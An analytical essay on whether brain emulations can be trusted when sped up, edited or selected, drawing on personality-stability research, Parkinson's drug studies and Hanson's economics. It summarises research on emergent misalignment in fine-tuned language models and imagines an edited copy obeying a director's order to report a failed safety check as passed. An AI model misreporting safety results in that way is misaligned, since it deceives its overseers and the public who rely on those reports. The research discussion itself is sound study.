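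The most obvious human comparison for long isolation is a winter in Antarctica, which lasts less than a year. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience that much time in about twelve and a half hours, so even a perfect understanding of how such crews cope would cover only its first half-day. The crews also knew roughly when they would get out, which a copy might not.

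### A career in a week

The researcher's record covers 20 years, with about 15 chances a year to gain by breaching trust. At 1,000 times human speed, the copy lives another 20 years in 7.3 calendar days. The table repeats this calculation for other speeds. Its last column uses the upper bound of 1% per occasion from her record.

| Speed factor | Calendar time for 20 subjective years | Subjective length of a one-hour review | Occasions per calendar year | Average breaches per calendar year, at most |
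|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 1 hour | 15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 4 years | 5 hours | 75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 73 days | 4 days | 1,500 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 days | 42 days | 15,000 | 150 |

The table includes a speed factor of 5 because the 2026 memo predicts that the first human emulations will run at up to about five times human speed. The problems in this section would be fairly mild for those emulations and would become severe only as hardware improves.

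The 150 breaches in the bottom row result from her having many more opportunities, even though her character hasn't changed. A group of 1,000 human employees would also face 15,000 occasions in a year, but each of them would age only one year while the copy ages 1,000. Their employer would also have dozens of managers, whereas the copy's managers have only one year to watch her through all 1,000 of hers.

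To supervise her as closely as an ordinary employee, they would need to hold her annual review every 8.8 hours and her weekly meeting every ten minutes. They could not keep up with her paperwork either. If she writes only 500 words per subjective day, she produces half a million words per calendar day, which would take a person 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Her character may also change, and her record is too short to rule out a slow change for the worse. Suppose her chance of a breach starts at 0.01% per occasion and doubles every 20 subjective years. In the first 20 years she would commit an average of 0.04 breaches, so she would have about a 96% chance of a spotless record, and nobody could distinguish her from someone who wasn't changing. After 200 subjective years, or 73 calendar days, the chance would be about 10% per occasion, and she would have committed about 44 breaches.

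### How much adults change

Psychologists have followed the same people for decades to see whether such drift happens. Their usual measure is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a trait at one time and their scores later. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

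Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. Over an interval of 6.7 years, the average was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70, which suggests that personality grows steadily more stable until late middle age. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues with 178,503 participants, also found that stability rises early in life, but found little evidence of a further rise after 25. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a 60-year-old original will drift much less than a 30-year-old one.

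Correlations are lower over longer periods. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reports on a group of 1,208 Scottish children whose teachers rated them at about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same scales, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The researchers combined the six ratings into one trait called dependability, which is fairly close to what an employer would want to know. They found no significant relationship between dependability at 14 and at 77. A more complex model that allowed for differences between raters gave estimated correlations of 0.26 for stable moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second narrowly missed significance.

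This is weaker evidence of change than it sounds. Nobody proposes to scan a 14-year-old, and teachers may judge character differently from spouses. The measurements were also rough, since even at 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with others' ratings of them. Studies that begin in adulthood are more useful, and Harris and colleagues cite two long ones. In one, 99 men took the same personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, and their scores on its 13 scales had correlations between 0.28 and 0.74. In the other, Harvard alumni assessed at about 22 and again at about 67 had correlations of about 0.2 for neuroticism and extraversion and 0.38 for openness.

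A correlation of 0.5, near the middle of the range for the 99 men, allows a lot of change. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and an operator scans someone who is more conscientious than 98% of people. Thirty years later she would probably still be well above average, but she would have about a one in eight chance of being below it. Some of that apparent change would be error in the questionnaire. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through those 30 years in 11 days.

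Rank-order stability also misses any change that everybody shares. If a whole sample became a little less honest, the correlation could still be 1. This is a serious omission for emulations, because a thousand copies of one person in the same environment might all shift in the same direction.

Studies of values are shorter but in some ways more relevant. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used long-running German data on a group of highly educated peace activists and a sample of the general population, and found that people's values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than before. The longest studies of adult values mentioned in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* cover 18 and 26 years.

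*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three causes of such change suggested by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who studies values: events in society, physical decline, and life events such as marriage or retirement. A fast copy would avoid physical decline. She would also see little of human history, since only one year of it would pass during her 1,000 years. But the society of fast emulations would have its own history of crises and quarrels, and living in it, she would go through many more life events than a human could.

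### Past the end of the evidence

Studies of human stability can follow people for at most a lifetime, and the longest ones lose most of their participants well before that. By the time Harris and colleagues tried to trace the 1,208 Scottish children, 417 had died and others had emigrated or could not be found. The 174 who took part had been brighter and more dependable than average as children. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) describe *Sixteen going on sixty-six* as the first study to use people's own reports at both ends of a 50-year interval. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would pass the 50-year mark in 18 days and the 63-year mark in 23.

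After that an operator has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on whether stability keeps falling or levels off. Replication Index's blog post *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) discusses a large German panel that measured personality four times over 12 years, which is too short a period to settle the question. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) looks at a longer period. An earlier model had put the lasting share at 80% for the oldest people and implied that correlations would be about the same after 20 years as after ten. In MIDUS, a long-running American study, they differed, so the model had probably overestimated the lasting share.

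Two made-up curves show how much depends on this. In the first, the correlation falls by 2% of its current value every year. In the second, 70% of the differences are permanent and the other 30% fade by a tenth each year.

| Subjective years | Steady fall | Permanent core |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

A ten-year study could hardly tell the two curves apart, and a 20-year study could do so only if it were a good one. The copy reaches 200 years in 73 days. By then, her original's character would be almost no guide to hers on one curve, but still a decent guide on the other. The permanent core may also not hold as well in a copy as it does in people. People's traits may stay stable partly because their surroundings do, and the scan copies only the brain.

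Hanson instead argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their environment, become inflexible with experience. He expects that within "a subjective few centuries" an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. In 1994 he allowed that this might take a few hundred or a few thousand years, and added that the emulation might instead go crazy in some unknown way. At 1,000 times human speed, three subjective centuries take 110 days.

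Hanson's claim that minds become inflexible with age is a conjecture by analogy, since no human brain has lived for even 130 years. The finding that trait stability barely rises after age 25 doesn't obviously support it, though someone could become slow to learn without her traits becoming more fixed. If Hanson is right, inflexibility might help an operator who wants the copy's values to stay the same. But those values would become fixed only after generations among fast emulations, and by then they might differ from the original's. An inflexible copy would also be harder to correct.

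Hanson is more optimistic about ageing within the normal range. He expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes, and be more trusting and conscientious. Some evidence is consistent with this. *Longitudinal Stability and Change in the Big Six* reports that American adults rated themselves higher on honesty and propriety as they got older, based on four annual surveys of 858 people. Bleidorn and colleagues also found that people's personalities mature on average, mainly in early life, and that emotional stability rises steadily across the lifespan.

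An operator could reasonably take this as a point in favour of a copy who ages from a subjective 45 to 65, but it is a much weaker reason to trust her at 300. It also depends on why people mature. If experience is the cause, emulations should mature too. If part of the cause is that an ageing body has less energy for misbehaviour, a copy whose simulated body never ages may miss that part of the effect. People's own reports of their honesty are also an awkward source, because a practised liar would rate herself as honest.

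### Whether endorsed drift is harmless

In the 2025 discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a commenter said that his values had changed over the past ten years, so a copy running much faster than him would quickly diverge from him. The essay's author replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change, so divergence isn't necessarily bad.

The commenter thought most of this endorsement was an illusion. He estimated that about 70% of it was tautology, because people judge their changes by the values they now hold, and 20% was rationalisation after the fact. He thought only the remaining 10% was the kind of consistency that matters, where his past self would have approved of the change if asked. He could easily imagine becoming someone he would now find horrifying after hundreds of years. Another participant replied that his own past self did endorse his current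 one, and blamed the commenter's trouble on a lack of skill.

The commenter's percentages are invented, but his main point is right. A copy will approve of her new values whether she has become kinder or more ruthless. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a copy has drifted badly, and that she would endorse her new values 90% of the time if they were bad and 95% of the time if they were good. Hearing her endorse them should lower his estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 9.5%.

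Emulation allows a better version of the question, because an operator can start a copy from an old saved state and ask whether she approves of what her older self now does. Her approval would be real evidence and would answer most of the commenter's objection. Her answer would be less conclusive if centuries of experience separated the two. The younger copy might reject changes that came from honest learning, much as a scientist of 1800 might reject modern physics. She might also approve too easily, because the older copy would have had centuries of practice at explaining herself.

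Asking her in small steps creates a different problem, because each copy might approve of the next, 20 subjective years older, even though the first would be appalled by the last. If each step independently preserved 95% of what the previous copy cared about, about 8% of what the first copy cared about would remain after 50 steps, or 1,000 subjective years.

Even sincere approval from her earlier self might not be enough for everyone else. Suppose she comes to believe, after long and careful thought, that fast emulations matter more than the humans they work for. Her original might have agreed after the same thinking, and she might conceivably be right. But the people relying on her trusted her because she put their safety first, and she no longer does. The author seems to accept much of this, since he says elsewhere in the essay that an emulation would tend to drift from its original without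 deliberate countermeasures. One countermeasure is to restart her regularly from a saved state.

### What the extra time could buy

The argument for taking these risks is that the extra time could be very valuable. Salamon based her example of a four-year lead on her estimate of how far the United States was ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. In an arms race, the leader is tempted to skip safety work to move faster. If emulations could turn four years into 4,000, the leader would have much less reason to skip it.

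She also saw an advantage in how slow computers would seem to a sped-up emulation, which Hanson treats as a nuisance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, jokingly proposed a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Salamon suggested that the law would stop applying to emulations, because they would speed up along with the computers, and that they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

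The slowness also limits what they could do with the 4,000 years. An AI training run that takes a month would last 82 subjective years, and only 48 could be run one after another in a four-year lead. The copies would have plenty of time to do mathematics, read code and argue about designs, but they would not get much more experimental data than a human team. They could also use the time to build dangerous AI. Salamon acknowledged that if human researchers can design an AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner.

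The project could get most of the benefit with much less drift by running many slower copies instead of having a single mind work for 4,000 years. The computing power an emulation needs is roughly proportional to its speed, so 100 copies at ten times human speed need about as much as one copy at 1,000 times, though they need more memory. Over four calendar years, the 100 copies would do the same 4,000 subjective years of work, but each would age by only 40 years, which is a long career but within the range psychologists have studied. A one-hour human review would take up ten hours of a copy's subjective time instead of six weeks.

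The slower team would be worse at problems where each step depends on the one before, because no chain of thought could be longer than 40 years. Its members might also share blind spots, and they would produce just as much text for humans to read. At 15 temptations a year for each member, the team would face 60,000 in total, as many as the single fast copy, and the 1% bound would still allow up to 600 breaches.

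## Editing a copy for productivity or loyalty

Unlike a speedup, an edit changes the program a copy runs or directly overwrites part of the copy's state, so premise 3 fails at a moment the operator chooses. The original's record is still some evidence about how the edited copy will behave. If somebody improves a copy's typing, the copy is presumably about as honest as before. But it is hard to be sure which edits leave honesty alone, because brains don't keep skills separate from scruples. Salamon, who warned that edited brains can become inhuman fast, compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for software so tangled that a change in one place can have effects almost anywhere.

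### What the record still supports

Training is the mildest edit, because it works through the copy's own senses and ability to learn. The researcher learned new methods throughout her career and stayed honest, which is fairly good evidence that her copy would stay honest after a statistics course. It is much weaker evidence about a course that lasts 50 subjective years or rewards her for things she used to disapprove of. During training, she can also notice that she is learning something bad and object, which she can't do if her connections are altered before she wakes up.

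An operator can deal with a copied researcher's fatigue by restarting her from a rested state or by editing the program so that she never gets tired. Restarting leaves the program unchanged and puts her in a condition she was in on most mornings of her record. After the edit, she could be in her sixtieth hour of work without tiredness, and her record has no example of how she behaves then. The edit might also remove the feeling of tiredness but not the need for sleep, in which case her judgement would get worse while she felt fine.

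A simulated drug changes how neurons respond wherever it acts, for as long as the operator leaves it on. If the original drank coffee every day for 20 years, she built her record of good conduct while on caffeine, so nearly all of it still applies to a copy given a similar simulated dose. For a stimulant she never took, the operator has to rely on how other people responded to it. No human has taken a drug that acts on only one part of the brain, like the one Scott Alexander imagined, so the operator would have no evidence from other people either.

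The effects of altered connections are harder to assess. The record is still evidence of any dispositions that don't depend on the altered circuits, but nobody can yet identify those dispositions.

Added capacity could make a copy's record weaker evidence of her trustworthiness, even if every old connection stayed in place. Suppose she can now hold a thousand facts in mind at once. She turned down 300 chances to gain by breaking someone's trust, but those were chances a person with an ordinary memory would notice. She may now see ways to deceive people that had never occurred to her, and nobody knows how she will respond to them.

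All this favours small, reversible edits. A small edit probably leaves more of the record intact, and if the copy's conduct changes, the operator knows which edit to suspect. He can withdraw a simulated drug or go back to a saved state. But withdrawing the drug doesn't remove what the copy learned or decided while she was on it, and going back to the saved state also throws away her good work since then.

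It is also hard to know which edits will have only small effects. Brains cope fairly well with ageing and minor injuries, which animals have always faced, but they did not evolve to handle an engineer changing one type of receptor and leaving everything else alone. The nearest human evidence comes from medicine.

### Drugs for Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that neurons use as a signal, and have increasing trouble moving. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that these drugs also act on the brain's reward pathways. Some patients develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, which can lead to legal and criminal problems.

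Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg. Signs of the disorder appeared in 15.4% of the 253 patients who took an agonist and 6.9% of the 217 who didn't. If the drug caused the whole difference, it produced about one extra case for every 12 people who took it. This estimate is uncertain because doctors chose who took the drug, and the researchers detected the disorders with a single item on a rating scale. But sex and other medicines did not explain the result, and age at diagnosis made little difference. In 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders also became more common among those taking agonists.

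A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson’s. That comparison can't show whether the drug or the disease is responsible. The same problem affects *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018), which combined 14 studies covering 2,371 patients and 2,168 healthy people. The Spanish study also found that the risk rose with the dose of agonist, as expected if the drug is a cause. Patients with the disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality, or a disorder of the same kind, before they developed Parkinson’s.

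This last finding is only partly reassuring for an operator. A careful, unimpulsive original may well be at lower risk than the average patient. But the drug may bring out tendencies that a person has always kept under control, and an operator can't tell from a spotless record whether someone has them.

Estimates of how common the disorders are vary widely. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016) interviewed 217 patients in Shanghai for *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, had a specialist check the possible cases, and confirmed nine, or about 4%. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil, or 47%, but this figure came from a screening questionnaire, and half of the 42 had binge eating. Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted, though the patients may also have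 differed. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but only 4.2% reported pathological gambling, which is closer to what an employer would worry about.

The European survey also gives some support to the case for reversible edits. Most of the behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped, as we would expect if the effect usually fades. However, a survey can't show that any particular person recovered.

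Most patients on these drugs don't develop the disorders. In Luxembourg, about 214 of the 253 patients showed no sign of one. A trusted copy given a similar drug probably wouldn't develop one either. But copies of one person tend to fail together, so if an operator gave the drug to 1,000 of them, there might be about a one in 12 chance that nearly all would change.

### Electrodes and injuries

Deep brain stimulation is a more local treatment for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons implant electrodes, and a device sends electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Researchers still disagree about whether this changes people's personalities.

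*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* compared 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients scored lower on persistence and self-transcendence (roughly, a sense of being part of something larger) after stimulation, and their relatives said the patients thought ahead less before acting. But the patients were also taking less dopamine medication by then, which could have affected their behaviour. The researchers also used more than a dozen scales, so chance alone could easily produce one such result.

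Another research group found less change. Its earlier studies, described in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, showed no significant effect of stimulation on patients' values, as reflected in the activities they preferred. This measure is rather coarse, since a patient could keep gardening but become less honest. The group has since begun following patients for a year and asking both them and someone close to them about the traits they consider most characteristic.

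Better trials of deep brain stimulation would help, though perhaps not enough. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the weaknesses of the research. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that the trials other researchers have called for could show whether stimulation directly causes personality changes. A patient who can suddenly walk again might behave differently because her life has changed. The 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation* also points out that researchers don't agree on what personality is. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions some patients who became hypersexual and others who became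 apathetic. Averaging results over 40 patients could hide both changes, since they go in opposite directions.

The most famous evidence that brain damage can alter character is the nineteenth-century case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. An explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his brain. According to *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain*, Gage had been courteous and diligent, and he recovered physically and intellectually but became openly antisocial. If the story is accurate, a test of his abilities would not have detected the change in his character.

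Gage was an extreme case, and most frontal injuries probably change people's conduct less. *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia* reports that in the Vietnam Head Injury Study, people with damage only to the frontal lobes tended to show about 10% more aggressive and violent behaviour than people with other head injuries or none.

Editing a copy may be unsafe even if the operator avoids the frontal lobes. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) examined 61 published cases in which doctors suspected that a brain injury had caused aggression. Only 23 of the injuries were in the frontal lobe, and 22 were in the temporal lobe. But 42 of the 61 were in places whose activity normally rises and falls with that of one frontal region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damage outside the frontal lobe may therefore disturb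 the same network. The study included only aggressive patients, so it can't show how often such injuries make people aggressive.

An edit is more precise than an injury from an iron bar, and an operator could compare edited and unedited copies, which no doctor can do. But doctors choose treatments to help the patient and still sometimes change her conduct by accident. An operator who chooses edits to increase output has less reason to look for such changes.

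### Narrow training in language models

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found a somewhat similar problem in language models. Researchers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, after which the models also began to give toxic answers to general questions. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes replications of this "emergent misalignment" with bad medical advice and examples of cheating, and a case in which training on outdated bird classifications shifted a model's apparent identity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect broad but uneven across test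 questions. Other researchers object that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic, and recommend mixing in benign data. The analogy with brains supports the general worry that a narrow change can spread when a network uses the same connections for many purposes, but it doesn't tell us how often this would happen in an emulation. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of writer, and some researchers have traced the effect to internal features that represent personas, so fine-tuning may partly switch a model from one character to another. A human brain may have nothing comparable. The closest parallel is probably a copy whose employer trains her for years on work she considers dishonest. A simulated drug is a much weaker parallel.

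### Loyal to whom?

A director who is nervous about his copies may want to change their character on purpose, whereas in the cases above any change is a side effect. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, uses the term "emulation modulation" for adjusting the goals an emulation inherits, for example with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He notes that real drugs can already alter people's motivation to a limited extent. Emulations would make the research much easier, because experimenters could run controlled trials and reach every part of the brain. Bostrom leaves open whether the method would be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it becomes far more intelligent. He also worries that ethical limits could delay this research, so that emulations become dangerously capable before anyone has properly tested or adjusted their goals.

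Precision matters because a copy can be loyal to the director, the project's charter or the public, and a drug that makes her calmer or more attached to the people around her might not strengthen the intended loyalty. While the director behaves well, all three loyalties require roughly the same conduct, so nobody can tell which one the edit has strengthened. They conflict when he asks her to report a failed safety check as passed. The original would have refused, which is partly why her colleagues trusted her.

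A loyalty edit could reassure the director while making everyone else less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unedited copy has a 1% chance of doing something terrible on her own initiative. There is also a 10% chance that the director orders her to hide a dangerous result, and a 5% chance that she obeys if he does. The total risk to outsiders is about 1.5%. The edit cuts the first risk to 0.1% but raises her chance of obeying to 80%. She is now ten times less likely to act against the director, but the total risk to outsiders has risen to about 8%.

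This matters even if the director means well. With a deadline approaching, he might sincerely believe that the failed check is unimportant. An edited colleague might agree with him when an independent one would argue.

In principle, an edit could make a copy more independent, for example by making her more willing to report breaches to an outside inspector. Outsiders might then have better reason to trust her than they had to trust the original. But they would need good evidence that the edit did this and nothing else, and a director has little incentive to request such an edit. Requiring outside approval for any edit to motivation seems sensible, because a director can't judge impartially whether he needs someone who will disobey him.

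Outsiders couldn't learn much by asking the copy whether she was content. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) quotes Bostrom, who thinks operators could easily adjust emulated workers' moods with digital drugs or neurosurgery. He concludes that we can't infer the workers' moods from their living conditions. Outsiders can't infer living conditions from mood either, since a cheerful copy may be living in terrible ones.

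### Whether such edits wrong the copy

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making an emulation safe could easily mean treating it very badly. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts the resulting emulation, Emma, until she can think coherently. When overseers dislike one of her patterns of thought, an automated process removes it, in effect by making her frightened or anxious whenever it occurs. If she begins to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. She ends up with values that feel authentic to her and a strong aversion to reflecting on them. OpenMind also prepares special editions of her for armies and totalitarian regimes.

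Emma isn't a copy of any one person, so we couldn't use anyone's record to predict how she will behave. But an operator could use many of the same methods on a faithful copy. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits against her: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Brainwashing and stunting apply most directly to edits. By stunting they mean limiting her abilities for other people's benefit, such as by impairing her capacity to seek power or to revise her own values. They think there is a strong presumption against making an emulation safe in anything like this way, even if there is only a 1% chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to a human's. They don't claim that making an emulation safe ethically is impossible.

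Bradley and Saad consider how OpenMind could reply. It could say that Emma's life is good on the whole, perhaps because the company gives her a great deal of pleasure, and that otherwise she wouldn't exist. They answer that companies are unlikely to pay for this, just as most people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. Giving Emma a good life also wouldn't erase the wrong done to her. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that he can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. And pleasure for a later version of Emma doesn't compensate an earlier one whom the company deleted.

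OpenMind could also say that if it stopped, a less scrupulous rival would win. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning self-fulfilling, because companies that all act on it create the race they fear. They add that the leading company has a special duty not to encourage a race, though they admit the ethics of such races are difficult. I think OpenMind's argument is too strong to dismiss when a careless rival is close behind, but it is much weaker for a project with a four-year lead.

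Perhaps the company could make Emma want to be treated this way. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a conscious space probe that comes into existence longing to dive into the sun to collect data, and does so joyfully. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating such a probe would be innocent, and they point out that OpenMind couldn't create Emma with the right desires from the start and has to shape them through a long process she never agreed to. Her later consent can't justify the process that produced it, and that consent wouldn't be informed, because the company has to deceive her to test her.

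The argument about consent is weaker when the original is a known person. The researcher could read a list of proposed edits before her scan, take advice, and refuse. A copy who remembers agreeing to a simulated stimulant has much less to complain about than Emma. But the original can consent only to what she can foresee, and a loyalty edit could leave the copy unable to change her mind.

The ethical problem also affects trust. A copy who discovers that her employer has deceived her and altered her for his own benefit has a grievance that her original never had. He could remove the grievance with another edit, but that edit might have side effects that require a third.

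### How small edits add up

Suppose each edit independently has a 99% chance of preserving all the dispositions that matter for trust. The chance that those dispositions survive *n* edits is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten edits, 50% after 69 and 10% after 230. An operator who makes one edit per subjective month to a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would make 69 edits in just over two calendar days.

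This calculation assumes, for convenience, that the risks of the edits are independent. The true risk could be lower or higher. If the 1% is the chance that the operator's whole method is unsound, then either all the edits are safe or none is, and she still has a 99% chance of coming through all 69 unharmed. But edits can also interact, as medicines do. Two edits can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone, and 69 edits make 2,346 possible pairs.

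Damage can also be gradual, and the copy herself may then be no help in detecting it. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that made him an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But he might accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might even decide that five such pills were acceptable and a sixth was not.

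However, the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth pill has already taken five. He cares slightly less about pacifism, so another five pills look as acceptable to him as the first five did to the original. Each new Gandhi reasons the same way, until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, half of it is gone after 69 pills.

Asking the latest version of a copy to approve the next edit is a weak check for the same reason, and it is weaker still when the edits concern loyalty. Gandhi judges each pill by what is left of his own values, but a copy edited to trust the director may approve the next edit just because the director proposed it.

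The essay's remedy is to set a limit in advance and attach a penalty to breaking it. Gandhi could give a friend his most treasured possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill. Five is a somewhat arbitrary limit, but one he can keep is better than a perfect one he will renegotiate. For an edited copy, the limit must also bind the director, since he wants the next edit. He could, for example, agree to give outsiders control of the hardware if he exceeds it.

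An old saved state is a better judge of edits than the latest version, just as it is of drift over time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that emulation could preserve whole human minds for people to consult about future choices. Bostrom similarly suggests giving each enhancement to a few emulations first and having a panel of unenhanced colleagues study them before anyone else receives it. He would keep some unmodified originals on the panel through many rounds, because a flaw too small to notice in one round might become visible over several. He accepts that this would slow a project down, which could put it behind in a race, and that subtle flaws might still get through. The panel would have the most trouble judging edits that added capacity, because its members might not understand what the enhanced copies were doing.

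## Selecting among variants

An operator who refuses to edit emulations still has to choose which copy to run. He might start one from a state saved on a morning when it worked unusually well, or teach the same course to 1,000 copies and keep the fastest learner. Premise 5 then fails, because the original person's record describes how she usually behaved, and he has deliberately picked an unusual version of her. How much this matters depends on whether the quality he selected for tends to go with honesty.

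### Who volunteers

Selection begins before any emulation exists, because someone has to agree to be scanned. The first scans will probably destroy the brain and may well fail. People who volunteer while healthy are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk, which may make them less suited to careful work.

They may differ in other ways too. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. Readers who approved of his decision scored slightly higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.15) and on Machiavellianism, a calculating readiness to manipulate others (0.18). Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the fear that uploading will attract selfish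 people has some basis.

This is weak support. The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter, found that the link didn't hold up well, and then tried Machiavellianism instead, so that result needs replication. Their readers were also judging somebody else's decision, not deciding whether to volunteer themselves. Even at face value, the effect is modest. If willingness to volunteer matched approval perfectly and only the keenest 1% came forward, they would average about half a standard deviation above everyone else in Machiavellianism. (On a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) An operator who advertises for volunteers still has to take this effect into account, though one who scans a colleague he has trusted for 20 years can mostly ignore it.

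*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people who believe in an afterlife and feel that their lives matter are the least likely to approve of uploading. Earlier research had linked approval to fear of death. Someone who volunteers to escape death would be a poor fit for an operator who plans to delete her copies every hour. The operator would have to find another volunteer or change her attitude to deletion.

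Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of young people, who learn better. Younger originals have shorter records. Five years at 15 occasions a year gives 75 occasions without a breach, which puts the upper bound on the breach rate at 4% per occasion, compared with 1% for the researcher with a 20-year record. In 1994 Hanson also suggested that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival. The colleagues who could vouch for them might be dead by the time they were uploaded.

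Mistakes at this stage could last a long time. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, because those uploads would have more experience and employers would already know what they could do.

### Who is copied most

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that copying could make human values evolve very quickly. Values spread when the people who hold them leave more descendants who share them. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century, and a small group like that could eventually dominate a population. But this takes many generations, and Hanson thought the modern world was changing too fast for evolution to catch up. Children also pick up ideas from people other than their parents. A copy of an emulation starts with all of the original's values and can work immediately, so the main limits on copying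 are whether somebody will pay for the hardware and whether anyone will prevent it.

He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't particularly want more copies of herself. Somebody offers to lend her the money for a copy's hardware, and she accepts if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what is left after the repayments. She keeps accepting such offers as long as wages are high enough to meet that condition. As her copies drive wages down, lawyers who want more money stop making copies and eventually lose their jobs. The wage ends up near the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

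This could happen quickly. If only one of 1,000 different lawyers will make copies at the going wage, and her copies double in number every month, there will be 1,024 of her after ten months. She will then be the majority, even though none of the 1,000 has changed her values. A human group with nine children per couple would need about 115 years to grow 1,024-fold, assuming 25-year generations and that every child survives and stays in the group.

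Hanson expected the dominant values to soon be those of the few early uploads who were most willing to work for little pay and who valued life even when it was hard. After that, evolution would go only as fast as people's values could drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. But investors could speed it up, since they would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay their loans.

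Experimenters could speed up selection further by trying crude methods, such as simulated drugs or even torture, on copies started from identical states. Only the treatment would differ between copies, and if it failed, the experimenter could go back to the same starting point and try something else. Hanson didn't advocate such experiments and suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart. A member of a family of a million copies might therefore try even harder to be different, including in her values, which would give investors more to choose from without any editing.

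Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favor uploads who earned the best long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies, and would not make uploads as poor as possible. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and so eventually would those who made copies just because they liked having them. The most successful uploads would also think little of ending a copy whose venture had failed, seeing it as similar to forgetting a party because they had been too drunk.

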